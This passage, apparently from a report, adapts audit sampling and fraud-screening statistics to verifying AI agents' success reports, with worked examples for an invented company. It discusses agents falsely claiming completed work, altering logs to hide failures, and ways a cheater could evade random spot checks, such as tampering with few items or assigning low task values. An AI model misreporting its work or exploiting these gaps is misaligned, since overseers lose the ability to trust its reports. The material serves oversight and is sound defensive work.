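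The two checks also differ in cost. Once the airline has set up the queries, a program can compare each refund with the harness's and the processor's records for a few cents. A person needs perhaps ten minutes to work out a refund again, which costs $10 at $60 an hour. If all of the invented company's 10,000 monthly reports were about refunds, reworking every one by hand would cost $100,000 a month. The company could afford to run the automatic checks on every report, but would probably want a person to redo only some of the decisions.

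A check can also miss damage that nobody thought to look for. An agent might issue the right refund but cancel another passenger's booking by mistake, and a query about the refund would not reveal the cancellation. Comparing the whole database before and after the task would show both changes. This works well when only the agent is making changes. At an airline where many people and agents edit the same database, the checker would also need a record of who made each change.

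Even together, these checks would miss a mistake in the instructions. Suppose the customer asked to move to a later flight, but the airline's system passed this to the agent as a refund request. The agent would refund the correct amount, the processor would send it, and a person who worked out the refund from the same instructions would agree with the figure. To find the mistake, the checker would have to read the customer's original message.

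## How many reports to check: materiality, risk and sampling

The invented company can't afford a $30 check on each of its 10,000 monthly reports, so it has to choose how many to check. The number depends on how large an error it can accept and how much risk of missing a larger one it will take, and much less on how many reports are in the batch.

### Materiality and tolerable misstatement

An error in a company's accounts is material if correcting it would probably have changed the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* takes this definition from the board that writes American accounting rules. The same error can therefore be material to one reader and trivial to another. Suppose the stated value of a month's tasks at the invented company is $2,000,000, and the manager would take some work away from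 the agents if that figure were $80,000 too high. Materiality for this manager is then $80,000, or 4 percent of the stated value.

Auditors test accounts one part at a time, and errors in several parts can add up. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling, they set a tolerable misstatement for each part. This is the largest misstatement the part could contain without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong when combined with other errors. The company might accept $60,000 of false work in the 10,000 reports and leave the other $20,000 for errors elsewhere, such as tasks it priced too high.

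The cause of an error matters as well as its size. AS 2315 tells auditors to consider whether a misstatement came from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or fraud, and says that fraud ordinarily calls for a wider investigation. If an agent altered a log to hide a failed $40 task, the company should worry more about the other tasks where the agent could have done the same than about the $40.

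### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that a material misstatement exists and the auditor misses it. Auditors often break it into three factors:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor can change only detection risk, by testing more or less.

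Suppose the invented company will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. It assumes the worst about its agents and sets inherent risk at 100 percent. It also automatically compares reports with the harness's record, and it thinks this would reveal a $60,000 overstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50 percent. It can then allow a detection risk of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5), or 10 percent. Without the automatic comparison, it could allow only 5 percent and would need a larger sample.

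Critics of the model object that nobody can measure these factors. AS 2315 supports much of this objection, since it describes the inputs as the auditor's judgements and says that the model is not meant as a complete formula. If a more optimistic manager put control risk at 25 percent, the allowed detection risk would double to 20 percent, even though the agents were the same.

Another objection is that the factors aren't independent. The multiplication is correct only if detection risk means the chance of missing a misstatement that the controls have already missed, and such misstatements may be the hardest to find. Suppose the automatic comparison misses half of all material overstatements and the company's checks would miss 10 percent of them. Suppose also that the comparison misses every overstatement the checks would miss, because the same misleading records cause both to fail. The checks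 then miss 20 percent of the overstatements that reach them, and the real audit risk is 10 percent, twice what the company planned.

Even with perfect inputs, the model doesn't answer the question a manager is likely to ask, which is how far to trust a batch that has passed. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, answer it with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. They call the result the predictive value of a pass (PVP):

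PVP = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Here p is the chance, before any check, that the batch is sound, and q is the chance that an unsound batch passes. A sound batch is assumed to always pass. If p is 50 percent and q is 10 percent, then 100 of 200 batches are sound and pass, and 10 of the 100 unsound ones also pass. So about 9 percent of the batches that pass are unsound (10 of 110), although the audit risk is only 5 percent (10 of 200).

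The formula also shows that an inherent risk of 100 percent can't be a literal probability. If inherent and control risk were both literally 100 percent, every batch would be unsound, p would be zero, and a clean sample could not change that. Auditors who use 100 percent are choosing to rely only on their own tests.

The Bayesian version still needs a value for p, which in the first month is no easier to estimate than inherent risk. But the company can improve its estimate as it learns how earlier batches turned out, at least until it changes the model behind its agents.

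### Discovery sampling

The simplest sampling plan asks how many reports must all turn out accurate before the company can rule out a given rate of false ones. Auditors call this discovery sampling. If a share p of the reports is false (p no longer means the chance of a sound batch), a randomly chosen report is accurate with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all accurate with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the rate really is p, so it sets this probability equal to 1 minus the confidence it wants and solves for n:

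n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence and a rate of 1 percent, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so the company needs 299 clean checks, which cost $8,970. A rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many checks, so the company needs 2,995 to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent. In an example in AS 2315, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the rate is probably below 5 percent. The formula gives 59 items for that rate.

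Clean results from 299 checks "rule out" a false-report rate of 1 percent or more in the sense that, if the rate were that high, all 299 would come back clean no more than 5 percent of the time. The chance that the rate is below 1 percent also depends on how likely a low rate was before the checks, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question researchers about work their AI systems did, to find out whether any human understands it. It uses the same formula to calculate how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure. The last row of this table extends that calculation to a failure rate of 1 percent.

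| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues need only seventeen audits a quarter because they mainly want to detect a widespread loss of understanding. For lower failure rates, they recommend using signs of risk to choose what to audit. A company that wants to detect a rate of one false report in a hundred needs 27 times as many checks for the same confidence. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out an audit for AI research agents, also gives 90 clean runs as the number needed to rule out a failure rate of 5 percent with 99 percent confidence.

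The discovery formula treats each check as a fresh draw from an endless supply of reports. In a real batch, nobody checks the same report twice, so each accurate report found leaves slightly fewer accurate ones among the rest. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, allow for this in AFTUNE, a system that lets customers spot-check whether a cloud company trained or ran an AI model as agreed. The customer picks some blocks of the computation, and secure hardware repeats them. If k of N blocks are bad and the customer checks n, the chance of missing all the bad ones is

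(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with n factors in all.

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad, checking 10 at random finds at least one bad block about 65 percent of the time. The discovery formula gives nearly the same answer, because checking 10 blocks hardly changes the share of bad blocks among the rest.

Applied to agents' reports, the exact formula gives the number of clean checks needed for 95 percent confidence in batches of different sizes:

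| Reports in the batch | To rule out 1% false | To rule out 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 2,990 |

Ruling out a 1 percent rate takes only five more checks in a batch of a million reports than in a batch of 10,000. A randomly chosen report has the same 1 percent chance of being false in either batch, so each check reveals about as much. AS 2315 says that population size has "virtually no effect on sample size" unless the population is very small. Batch size matters more when the sample is a large part of the batch. For the invented company, correcting for batch size cuts the checks needed to rule out a 0.1 percent rate from 2,995 to 2,588, which would still cost about $78,000.

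This holds when the company cares about the rate of false reports. If it cares about the number, the sample has to grow with the batch. Bańka and Chudziak checked five claims from each of many sets of labeled claims, some of which contained exactly two false ones. When the sets grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of faulty sets that passed rose from 22 to 88 percent. If half of all sets were sound, the chance that a set that passed was sound fell from 82 to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected without checking. To keep that chance at 80 percent or more, a checker would have to examine 5 claims in a set of 10 and 40 in a set of 80. Long reports therefore need more checking than short ones if a single false claim matters. The checks in this experiment never made mistakes, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well people or AI judges would do.

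Very small samples rule out little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) lists office tasks that an agent attempted repeatedly. Several showed no damage in eight runs, but the 95 percent confidence interval still allowed a damage rate of up to 36.9 percent. With sixteen clean runs, the upper limit was 20.6 percent. On another task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs in a row would all be clean about a third of the time.

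A sample with errors can still be useful, but it supports a weaker conclusion. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives upper limits on the error rate for a sample of 300 checks. If the auditor finds no errors, the limit is 1.0 percent. With one error it rises to 1.6 percent, and with two to 2.1 percent.

All of this depends on drawing the sample at random after the reports are in. Jin and colleagues require the cloud company to commit to its records before it can learn which blocks the customer will check. They also note that a cheat who understands the method will tamper with as few blocks as possible, since a random sample is then less likely to include a tampered one. In agents' work, the equivalent would be one false report on a very large job. If every report is equally likely to be sampled, that one is no more likely to be checked than a report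 on a five-dollar correction.

### Monetary unit sampling

Auditors use monetary unit sampling to focus their checks on larger items. Every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, and the auditor examines the whole item that contains a selected dollar. An item worth $2,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be checked as one worth $200.

Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed the method with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan and presented it in 1963. According to National Academies Press, Stringer wanted a way to handle samples in which nearly every item is correct. The usual method estimates the margin of error from the variation among the errors found. If the sample contains no errors, there is no variation, so the estimated margin is zero, as if the auditor had checked everything.

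Such samples are common. In a study of 55 sets of customer balances, the median error rate was 2.4 percent, so a typical sample of 100 would contain two or three errors. The researchers had picked sets with many errors, so the usual rate is probably lower. Larger balances were also more likely to be wrong, so the median rate rose to 4.0 percent when the researchers counted dollars instead of balances. This is another reason to favour large items. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that errors in both financial and election audits are usually zero or small but occasionally large, and describes audits that choose batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain.

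AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, explains the method step by step, and a later edition, Lynford Graham's *Audit Sampling* (2019), still covers it. The invented company could apply it like this:

1. It sets the tolerable misstatement at $60,000 and accepts a 5 percent risk of approving a batch that is worse than this.
2. It looks up the reliability factor for a 5 percent risk, which is 3.0. The factor comes from the same reasoning as discovery sampling. If $60,000 of the $2,000,000 is false, each selected dollar has a 3 percent chance of being false, and about 100 clean selections (100 × 0.03 = 3) bring the chance of missing all the false dollars down to 5 percent.
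3. It divides $60,000 by 3.0 to get a sampling interval of $20,000. There are 100 such intervals in $2,000,000, so it needs 100 checks, which cost $3,000.
4. It picks a random starting point between $1 and $20,000, say $7,500. It then adds up the stated values of the reports in order and selects the reports that contain the 7,500th dollar, the 27,500th, the 47,500th and so on.
5. It fully checks each selected report.

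A report worth $200 has a 1 percent chance of being selected, one worth $5,000 has a 25 percent chance, and any report worth $20,000 or more is certain to be selected. The company must set these values itself, before the work starts. If agents set them, an agent could give its task a low value and make a check less likely.

If all 100 sampled reports are accurate, the upper limit on false work is the factor times the interval, 3.0 × $20,000, or $60,000. This equals the tolerable misstatement, so the batch passes. The best estimate of the false work is zero, and the $60,000 allows for the chance that the sample missed false reports.

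Now suppose an agent reports correcting all 40 customer records in a task valued at $400, but it corrected only 20. Half of the report is false, so it overstates the work by $200. Because the report represents a $20,000 interval, the company assumes that half of the interval is also false, which gives a projected error of $10,000.

One error in the sample also makes it more likely that the batch contains others. The reliability factor rises from 3.00 for no errors to 4.75 for one, and the company multiplies the projected error by the difference, 1.75:

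upper limit = $60,000 + 1.75 × $10,000 = $77,500

This is more than $60,000, so the batch fails. The actual misstatement may still be acceptable, since the best estimate is only $10,000, but the sample is too small to show it.

The company can now double the sample by halving the interval to $10,000, keeping the first 100 reports and checking another 100. If it finds no more errors, the upper limit falls to 3 × $10,000 plus 1.75 × $5,000, or $38,750, and the batch passes. AICPA allows this, but it gives a bad batch two chances to pass, which raises the risk of accepting one slightly above 5 percent. The company can also correct the errors it finds, look for their cause, or collect other evidence that lets it accept a higher detection risk.

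A sample of 100 is too small if the company expects some false reports. Suppose that 100 of its 10,000 reports are false, as in the original example, so the work is overstated by about $20,000, well within the tolerable $60,000. A sample of 100 would still include at least one false report about 63 percent of the time, and the batch would then fail. To avoid this, the AICPA's method allows for expected errors from the start. For a 5 percent risk, the company multiplies the expected $20,000 by 1.6 and subtracts the result from $60,000, which leaves $28,000. Dividing by 3.0 gives an interval of about $9,300 and a sample of 215. The batch could then pass with two wholly false reports in the sample, and its chance of passing would rise from 37 to about 64 percent. The larger sample mainly reduces the risk of rejecting an acceptable batch, because the risk of accepting a bad one was already 5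 percent.

A higher detection risk reduces the sample. If the company can rely on its automatic comparison to catch half of all material overstatements, it can allow a detection risk of 10 percent. The factor for 10 percent is 2.31, so the interval is $60,000 / 2.31, or about $26,000, and the sample falls from 100 to 77. The table gives the number of checks for other cases, assuming an audit risk of 5 percent and no expected errors.

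| Chance that controls leave a $60,000 overstatement (IR × CR) | Allowed detection risk | Factor | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 3.0 | 100 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.31 | 77 |
| 36% | 14% | 2.0 | 67 |
| 14% | 37% | 1.0 | 34 |

The company can safely do fewer checks only if its controls work as well as it believes. In the last row, it drops two-thirds of the original checks based on an estimate of how well those controls work.

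Monetary unit sampling works best for finding overstatements. It can't select an item recorded at zero, and it seldom selects one whose recorded value is far too low. Like vouching, it starts from the reports, so it can't find requested work that no report mentions.

### Dividing reports into groups

In stratified sampling, the checker divides the items into groups, samples each separately and combines the results. The AICPA gives the example of an electrical supplier whose customers owe it $4.25 million. The auditor checks the five largest balances in full and samples 110 of the others.

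| Group | Recorded amount | Amount checked | Overstatement found | Projected to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest balances | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Other balances of $3,000 or more | $2,500,000 | $739,000 | $6,300 | $21,300 |
| Balances under $3,000 | $1,250,000 | $62,500 | $750 | $15,000 |

The auditor checked only 5 percent of the money in the last group, so the $750 of error found there projects to $15,000. The total projected error is $37,300. The auditor decides that this is far enough below the tolerable amount of $130,000 to accept the balance.

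Reports can also be grouped by risk instead of value. Suppose the invented company has 2,000 reports on a difficult kind of task, of which 10 percent are false, and 8,000 on routine tasks, of which 0.5 percent are false, so that 2.4 percent are false overall. If the company checks 300 reports chosen from the whole batch, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points. If it checks 155 difficult and 145 routine ones, the typical error falls to about 0.7 points. It would need about 520 checks to match that accuracy without grouping.

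When the company combines the results, it has to weight each group by its share of all reports. About 16 of the 300 checked reports would be false, or 5.4 percent, but that figure is too high because the company deliberately checked a disproportionate number of difficult tasks. The weighted rate is 0.2 × 10 percent + 0.8 × 0.5 percent = 2.4 percent.

### Combining machine scores with full checks

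An AI judge can give every report a suspicion score for far less than $30. Its scores may be wrong, and nobody knows in advance how wrong they will be for a new batch. Statistical methods can use these scores to reduce the number of full checks without letting the judge's mistakes bias the result.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a sampling method for auditors. It aims to estimate what fraction of the total money is misstated, to a chosen accuracy and confidence, with as few full checks as possible. The auditor can choose items in proportion to their value multiplied by a score for how suspicious they look, so large, suspicious items are the most likely to be picked. Results from items that were more likely to be picked then count for less in the estimate.

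A batch of two $100 reports shows how this removes the bias. Report A is entirely false and report B is accurate, so half of the money is misstated. Suppose the judge rightly suspects A, so the auditor picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The estimate is zero if the auditor picks B, and if the auditor picks A, it is A's share of the money divided by its chance of selection, 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. Over many draws, the estimate averages 0.8 × 62.5 percent, or 50 percent, which matches the share that is actually misstated.

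If the judge suspects the wrong report and the probabilities are reversed, drawing A gives an estimate of 250 percent and drawing B still gives zero. The average is again 50 percent, but the individual estimates vary widely. Bad scores therefore make the estimate less precise, and the auditor needs more checks to compensate. They don't change the average, as long as every false report has some chance of selection.

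Shekhar and colleagues also offer a safer method for scores of unknown quality. The auditor selects items by value alone and uses the scores only to adjust the estimate. It measures how closely the scores have matched the results so far, and gives them little weight if the match is poor.

Their method also avoids giving a bad batch a second chance. After each check, it recalculates a range for the misstated fraction, and with 95 percent confidence, every range contains the true value. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. The proof imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value of the fraction. The gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 when betting against the true value, so the auditor can discard any value against which the gambler has done that well.

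In simulations, choosing items by value took fewer checks than choosing them at random, and using scores within 10 percent of the truth reduced the number further. Scores that accurate may be hard to get for agents' reports. The work received funding from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, but the main tests used invented accounts.

Prediction-powered inference is a related method for estimating a rate. A judge labels all the reports, a person fully checks a random few, and the difference between the two on those few corrects the judge's total:

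corrected rate = judge's rate − average of (judge's label − true label) in the checked sample

Each label is 1 for a false report and 0 for an accurate one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected rate is right on average at any sample size if the person's checks are correct and both sets of reports come from the same population.

Suppose a person checks 300 of the company's reports and finds that 9, or 3 percent, are false. The judge flagged 21 of the same 300, or 7 percent, so its rate was 4 points too high. It flagged 6 percent of the other 9,700 reports, and subtracting the 4 points gives a corrected rate of 2 percent.

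The correction removes the bias but can add noise. If the judge caught 8 of the 9 false reports and wrongly flagged 13 accurate ones, the corrected estimate would typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the person's 300 checks alone. The error is larger because false reports are rare and the judge's false alarms outnumber them.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, based on how useful they are. Here the best weight is about 0.37. The estimate becomes 2.6 percent, with a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is as precise as about 430 human checks without the judge. The judge is useful for reducing the number of human checks needed, but it is far from replacing them.

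The correction helps most when somebody would otherwise take the judge's scores at face value. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested nine statistical tests in simulations with no real difference to find. Ordinary tests on uncorrected scores from biased judges found differences anyway, while the corrected tests kept false positives near the intended rate. Earlier research had found that the correction can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few human checks, so the paper's software requires at least 15.

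These methods estimate how many reports are false. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method for limiting how many false ones go unchecked. A person checks every decision below a confidence threshold and a random few above it. The method raises the threshold when the random checks reveal too many errors and lowers it when the person keeps finding errors in decisions below it. Over time, the share of all errors that go unchecked settles near a target, such as 10 percent, however unreliable the confidence scores are, though the person has to check more decisions when the scores are poor.

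The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The possible gap between the target and the actual share includes a term equal to 1 divided by the product of the spot-check rate and the number of errors. With spot checks on 5 percent of the confident decisions, this term is 20 percentage points after 100 errors and 1 point after 2,000. The invented company, with 100 false reports a month, would need 20 months to reach 2,000 errors, and might change its agents several times before then.

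### What a clean sample leaves open

If 294 checks all come back clean, 9,706 reports remain unchecked, and as many as 99 of them could be false without making that result very surprising. If the batch passes the monetary test, up to $60,000 of the work, or 300 average tasks' worth, may still be false. A manager who relies on the monthly total can accept this, but someone who acts on a single report can conclude from the clean sample only that the report is probably true. To be certain that no more than $60,000 was false, the company would have to check reports worth $1,940,000.

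Some reports have no tolerable rate of error. Suppose an agent reports that it tested last night's backup and that the data can be restored. If the task's stated value is $50, the report has a 0.25 percent chance of being checked under monetary unit sampling, even though the company could lose all its records if the report is false. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk. The company should do the same and sort its reports by the harm a false one could do, not by the task's stated value, though this works only for dangers somebody has thought of. If 40 reports a month concern backups, checking them all costs $1,200.

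A larger sample also doesn't correct a faulty check. AS 2315 calls this nonsampling risk, and notes that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a material misstatement. Suppose a check catches 87 percent of false reports and wrongly flags 2.2 percent of accurate ones, roughly as FaithDetector did with individual claims. If 1 percent of reports are false, the check will flag about 3 percent. Increasing the sample from 300 reports to 300,000 will bring the measured rate closer to 3 percent, which is still three times the true rate. The company can correct this error only by comparing the check's results with better evidence on some of the reports, as in prediction-powered inference.

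Small choices in an AI judge's instructions can lead it to wrong decisions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment with a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. The researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another, but the judge's agreement with people did not improve. Examples that leaned towards rejection had no such effect. The researchers tested only one judge, but the error is worrying for anyone checking success reports, because a judge that accepts too much will pass the false ones.

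Finally, false reports may come in clusters, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes on the same kind of task. Suppose the company's reports fall into 200 groups of 50 similar tasks, and every report in two of the groups is false, 100 in all. If the company picks 300 reports at random from the entire month, it will miss all the false ones only about 5 percent of the time, the same as if they were scattered. But if it saves effort by checking every report in six randomly chosen groups, it will miss them 94 percent of the time, because the reports in each group are all true or all false, and checking 50 of them reveals no more than checking one. Clustering also has an advantage, because once the company finds a false report, it can check similar tasks and will probably find more.

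Clusters cause more trouble when the company uses this month's results to predict next month's. A random sample describes only the batch it came from, and a new version of the model could introduce a new mistake into thousands of reports at once. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's agent system, gives no confidence intervals for agents' work in general, partly because its records may share users, tasks, software providers or repeated attempts. Old records may also contain no examples of a situation the agents will face next month. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, show that collecting more records of the same kind can't fill such a gap. They recommend spending part of the budget on trial tasks in situations the records don't cover.

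## Statistical warning signs of a false report

Even a well-planned sample leaves most of the invented company's 10,000 monthly reports unchecked. A statistical screen takes little enough computation to run on all of them. Checkers can use it to decide which reports to examine first, though it can't prove that a report is false. Accounting researchers have worked on such screens since the 1980s, because they usually see only a company's published accounts and not its invoices.

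In most of their methods, researchers estimate what the accounts would look like if managers had not interfered, then measure how far the real accounts depart from that estimate. *Earnings Management* explains that they attribute the whole difference to the managers, so any error in the estimate also makes their measure of interference wrong.

### Unexpected accruals

In 1991 the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones studied American companies that wanted protection from imports and so had a reason to report low profits. Jones used regression, which fits a formula to past data, to predict each company's accruals from its sales growth and its fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Accruals tend to rise with sales because customers owe more, and to fall with fixed assets because depreciation, the yearly charge for wear, lowers profit without cash leaving the company.

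Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney adjusted the formula in 1995. Managers who invent sales on credit increase both sales and the amount customers owe, so the modified Jones model subtracts the growth in receivables from the growth in sales:

expected accruals = a + b × (sales growth − receivables growth) + c × fixed assets

The regression estimates a, b and c. Researchers divide every term by the company's total assets to compare large companies with small ones. They treat the residual, actual accruals minus expected accruals, as suspect.

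Suppose a company has total assets of $100 million and fixed assets of $50 million. Its sales grew by $20 million and its receivables by $8 million, a difference of $12 million. If a is 0, b is 0.05 and c is −0.06, its expected accruals are 0.05 × 12 − 0.06 × 50, or −$2.4 million. If its actual accruals are $1 million, the residual is $3.4 million, or 3.4 percent of total assets.

A residual may mean very little, because honest companies have them too. Suppose honest companies' residuals typically vary by 9 percent of assets in either direction, and a researcher flags any company whose residual is higher than those of 95 percent of honest companies. This test would catch only about 14 percent of the companies that had inflated their accruals by 5 percent of assets.

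The real models have the same weakness. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested five of them on the two questions *Earnings Management* sets out, which are how often a measure detects earnings management and how it behaves when there is none. On randomly chosen companies, the models raised false alarms at about the intended rate, but they had little power to detect manipulation of a plausible size, 1 to 5 percent of assets.

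They also raised too many false alarms at companies with extreme performance. Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026) give the example of newly listed companies, which often have large positive residuals. Their managers may have inflated profits to sell the shares at a higher price, or the companies may really have been very profitable.

*Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* proposes matching each company with one that performs similarly and subtracting the second company's residual from the first's. This removes much of the effect of performance but adds the second company's random variation. In the example above, if the two residuals are otherwise unrelated, the test would catch about 11 percent of the manipulators instead of 14.

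### Profits just above zero

Another method is to examine the distribution of profits across many companies, which requires no estimate for any single company. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, sorted companies by the size of their profit and found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of the companies that would have had a small loss had managed their earnings to avoid it.

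One way to find unusual profit figures is to compare the number of companies in each band of profit with the numbers in the neighbouring bands. Suppose 100 companies report a moderate loss, 60 a small loss and 180 a small profit. If the numbers changed smoothly, about 140 companies, the average of 100 and 180, would report a small loss. That is about 80 more than did, and some of those 80 probably reported a small profit instead.

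The accounting researchers Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued that the method might create this gap. Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's profit by its market value, and companies with losses tend to have lower share prices. A loss of one cent on a $2 share is 0.5 percent of the price, while a profit of one cent on a $10 share is 0.1 percent. The division therefore pushes small losses further from zero than small profits. Leaving out companies with no recorded share price also removed more small losses than small profits.

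Burgstahler and Chuk (2014) defended the original explanation by pointing out that the gap is larger where companies have more to gain from meeting the target. Dividing by market value would not obviously explain this. Other researchers removed the suspected manipulation from reported profits and found that the gap disappeared. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because subtracting any imprecise estimate would blur a sharp gap. The pile-up is probably partly real, but auditors can't tell from it which of the 180 companies with small profits manipulated their results.

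### Scores from known frauds, and Benford's law

Researchers can also start from companies that were caught. Messod Beneish compared 74 companies that had manipulated their accounts with over 2,000 others, and in 1999 published a formula that combines eight ratios:

M = −4.84 + 0.920 × receivables + 0.528 × gross margin + 0.404 × asset quality + 0.892 × sales growth + 0.115 × depreciation − 0.172 × overheads − 0.327 × debt + 4.679 × accruals / total assets

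The first seven ratios compare this year with last year and equal 1 if nothing has changed. A company with no changes and no accruals scores −2.48. If its receivables grow by half relative to sales and its accruals reach 10 percent of assets, its score rises to −1.55, above −1.78, a common threshold for suspicion.

Patricia Dechow and colleagues later built the F-score from a larger set of SEC enforcement cases. The score is a company's estimated chance of a misstatement divided by the average chance, so a score of 2 means twice the average risk. About 0.4 percent of the yearly accounts in their data were known to be misstated, so even a company with a score of 2 had less than a 1 percent chance of a misstatement.

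The M-score did better than Jones-type residuals in at least one comparison with known frauds, where the residuals had no association with fraud. But both scores depend on detected frauds. The SEC may be more likely to pursue a company whose share price collapsed, and frauds that did less visible damage may have different warning signs.

Benford's law concerns the first digits of numbers. In many collections of financial amounts, the share that begin with the digit d is close to

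P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1 percent of amounts begin with 1 and only 4.6 percent with 9. Among 10,000 honest invoices, about 969 should have amounts that begin with 4, give or take about 30. If a clerk splits large purchases to keep each invoice below a $5,000 approval limit, an extra 150 invoices beginning with 4 would be obvious, but an extra 15 would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

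Benford's law also doesn't apply to amounts with a narrow range or a fixed price, so a shop that sells everything for $49 breaks it without any fraud. Multiplying every invoice by 1.1 leaves the pattern almost unchanged, so a company could inflate all of its sales by 10 percent and still pass. The numbers in agents' reports are mostly counts of files, tests and records, which often have a narrow range too, so the law is unlikely to help much there.

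### Warning signs in agents' reports

The idea behind the Jones model applies better to agents. A company can use reports that a person has already checked to learn how much activity a given claim normally involves. Suppose honest file reviews take about 6 + 0.4 × (number of files claimed) tool calls, and usually fall within 10 calls of that figure. An agent that claims to have reviewed 80 files should have made about 38 calls. If it made only 12, its report is worth checking.

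This screen will wrongly flag an agent that opened all 80 files with a single command, much as the Jones model wrongly flags a company that is growing unusually fast. When the record shows which files' contents reached the agent, counting those files, as Smyth and colleagues did, avoids this mistake and makes prediction unnecessary.

A checker can also look for an unusually large number of results just above a required minimum. Suppose the company requires tests to cover at least 80 percent of the code an agent writes. In one month, 130 reports list coverage of 76 or 77 percent, 40 list 78 or 79, and 310 list 80 or 81. If the counts changed smoothly, about 220 reports would list 78 or 79 percent, around 180 more than actually do. Agents may have invented the figures, but they may also have kept adding tests until they reached 80 percent and then stopped, which is what the company asked for.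 Measuring the coverage again for 30 of the 310 reports would help to show which explanation is right.

The clearest warning sign is that an agent claims to have made a change but took no action that could have changed anything. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, Advani found that agents that falsely recorded success had often looked up information such as a list of payments repeatedly and then stopped. Agents that recorded failure had more often tried the same change several times. A program that checks for this warning sign will still miss cases where the agent changed the wrong record.

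### Advani's text classifiers

Advani also trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases. The classifiers counted words and word pairs, giving more weight to those rare in other transcripts. For AppWorld, they used the names of the agents' actions instead.

Advani measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose two false reports score 0.9 and 0.5, and three true ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false report with a true one, and the false report scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect screen gives 1.

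The table shows the results for one type of classifier, which combines many small decision trees.

| What was new in the test | tau2-bench (customer service) | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual runs | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| The model behind the agent | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| The tasks | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| The domain (airline to retail or the reverse) | 0.67 | Not tested |

A much larger neural network did no better on new tasks, scoring 0.83 and 0.92. The classifiers transferred fairly well between models but badly between airline and retail work, where agents use different words. Classifiers trained on agents from 2024 had an AUROC of about 0.7 on newer agents.

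The 0.95 figure for AppWorld is less useful than it looks. All of those runs had failed, and the classifier had to separate agents that recorded success from agents that recorded failure, which a checker can read in the database. Only the tau2-bench test required the classifier to separate false claims of success from true ones, which is harder.

In the tau2-bench test, Advani identified false successes by phrases such as "has been processed" in the closing message, so a classifier could do well just by finding those phrases. But when Advani removed the 30 most informative words and phrases, the AUROC fell by only 0.001, and a classifier trained on everything except the closing message still scored 0.92. The phrases therefore probably don't explain most of the performance, though at least the first result came from the easier test, in which the tasks were not new to the classifier.

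A classifier can adapt to a new domain if somebody supplies examples from it. A simpler version reached 0.79 with 50 false successes and 50 honest failures, and 0.83 with 100 of each, but the tree-based version got worse. Collecting these examples may be expensive. If 1 percent of the invented company's reports are false, finding 100 false ones by checking reports at random would take about 10,000 full checks, or $300,000.

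### Learning only from successful work

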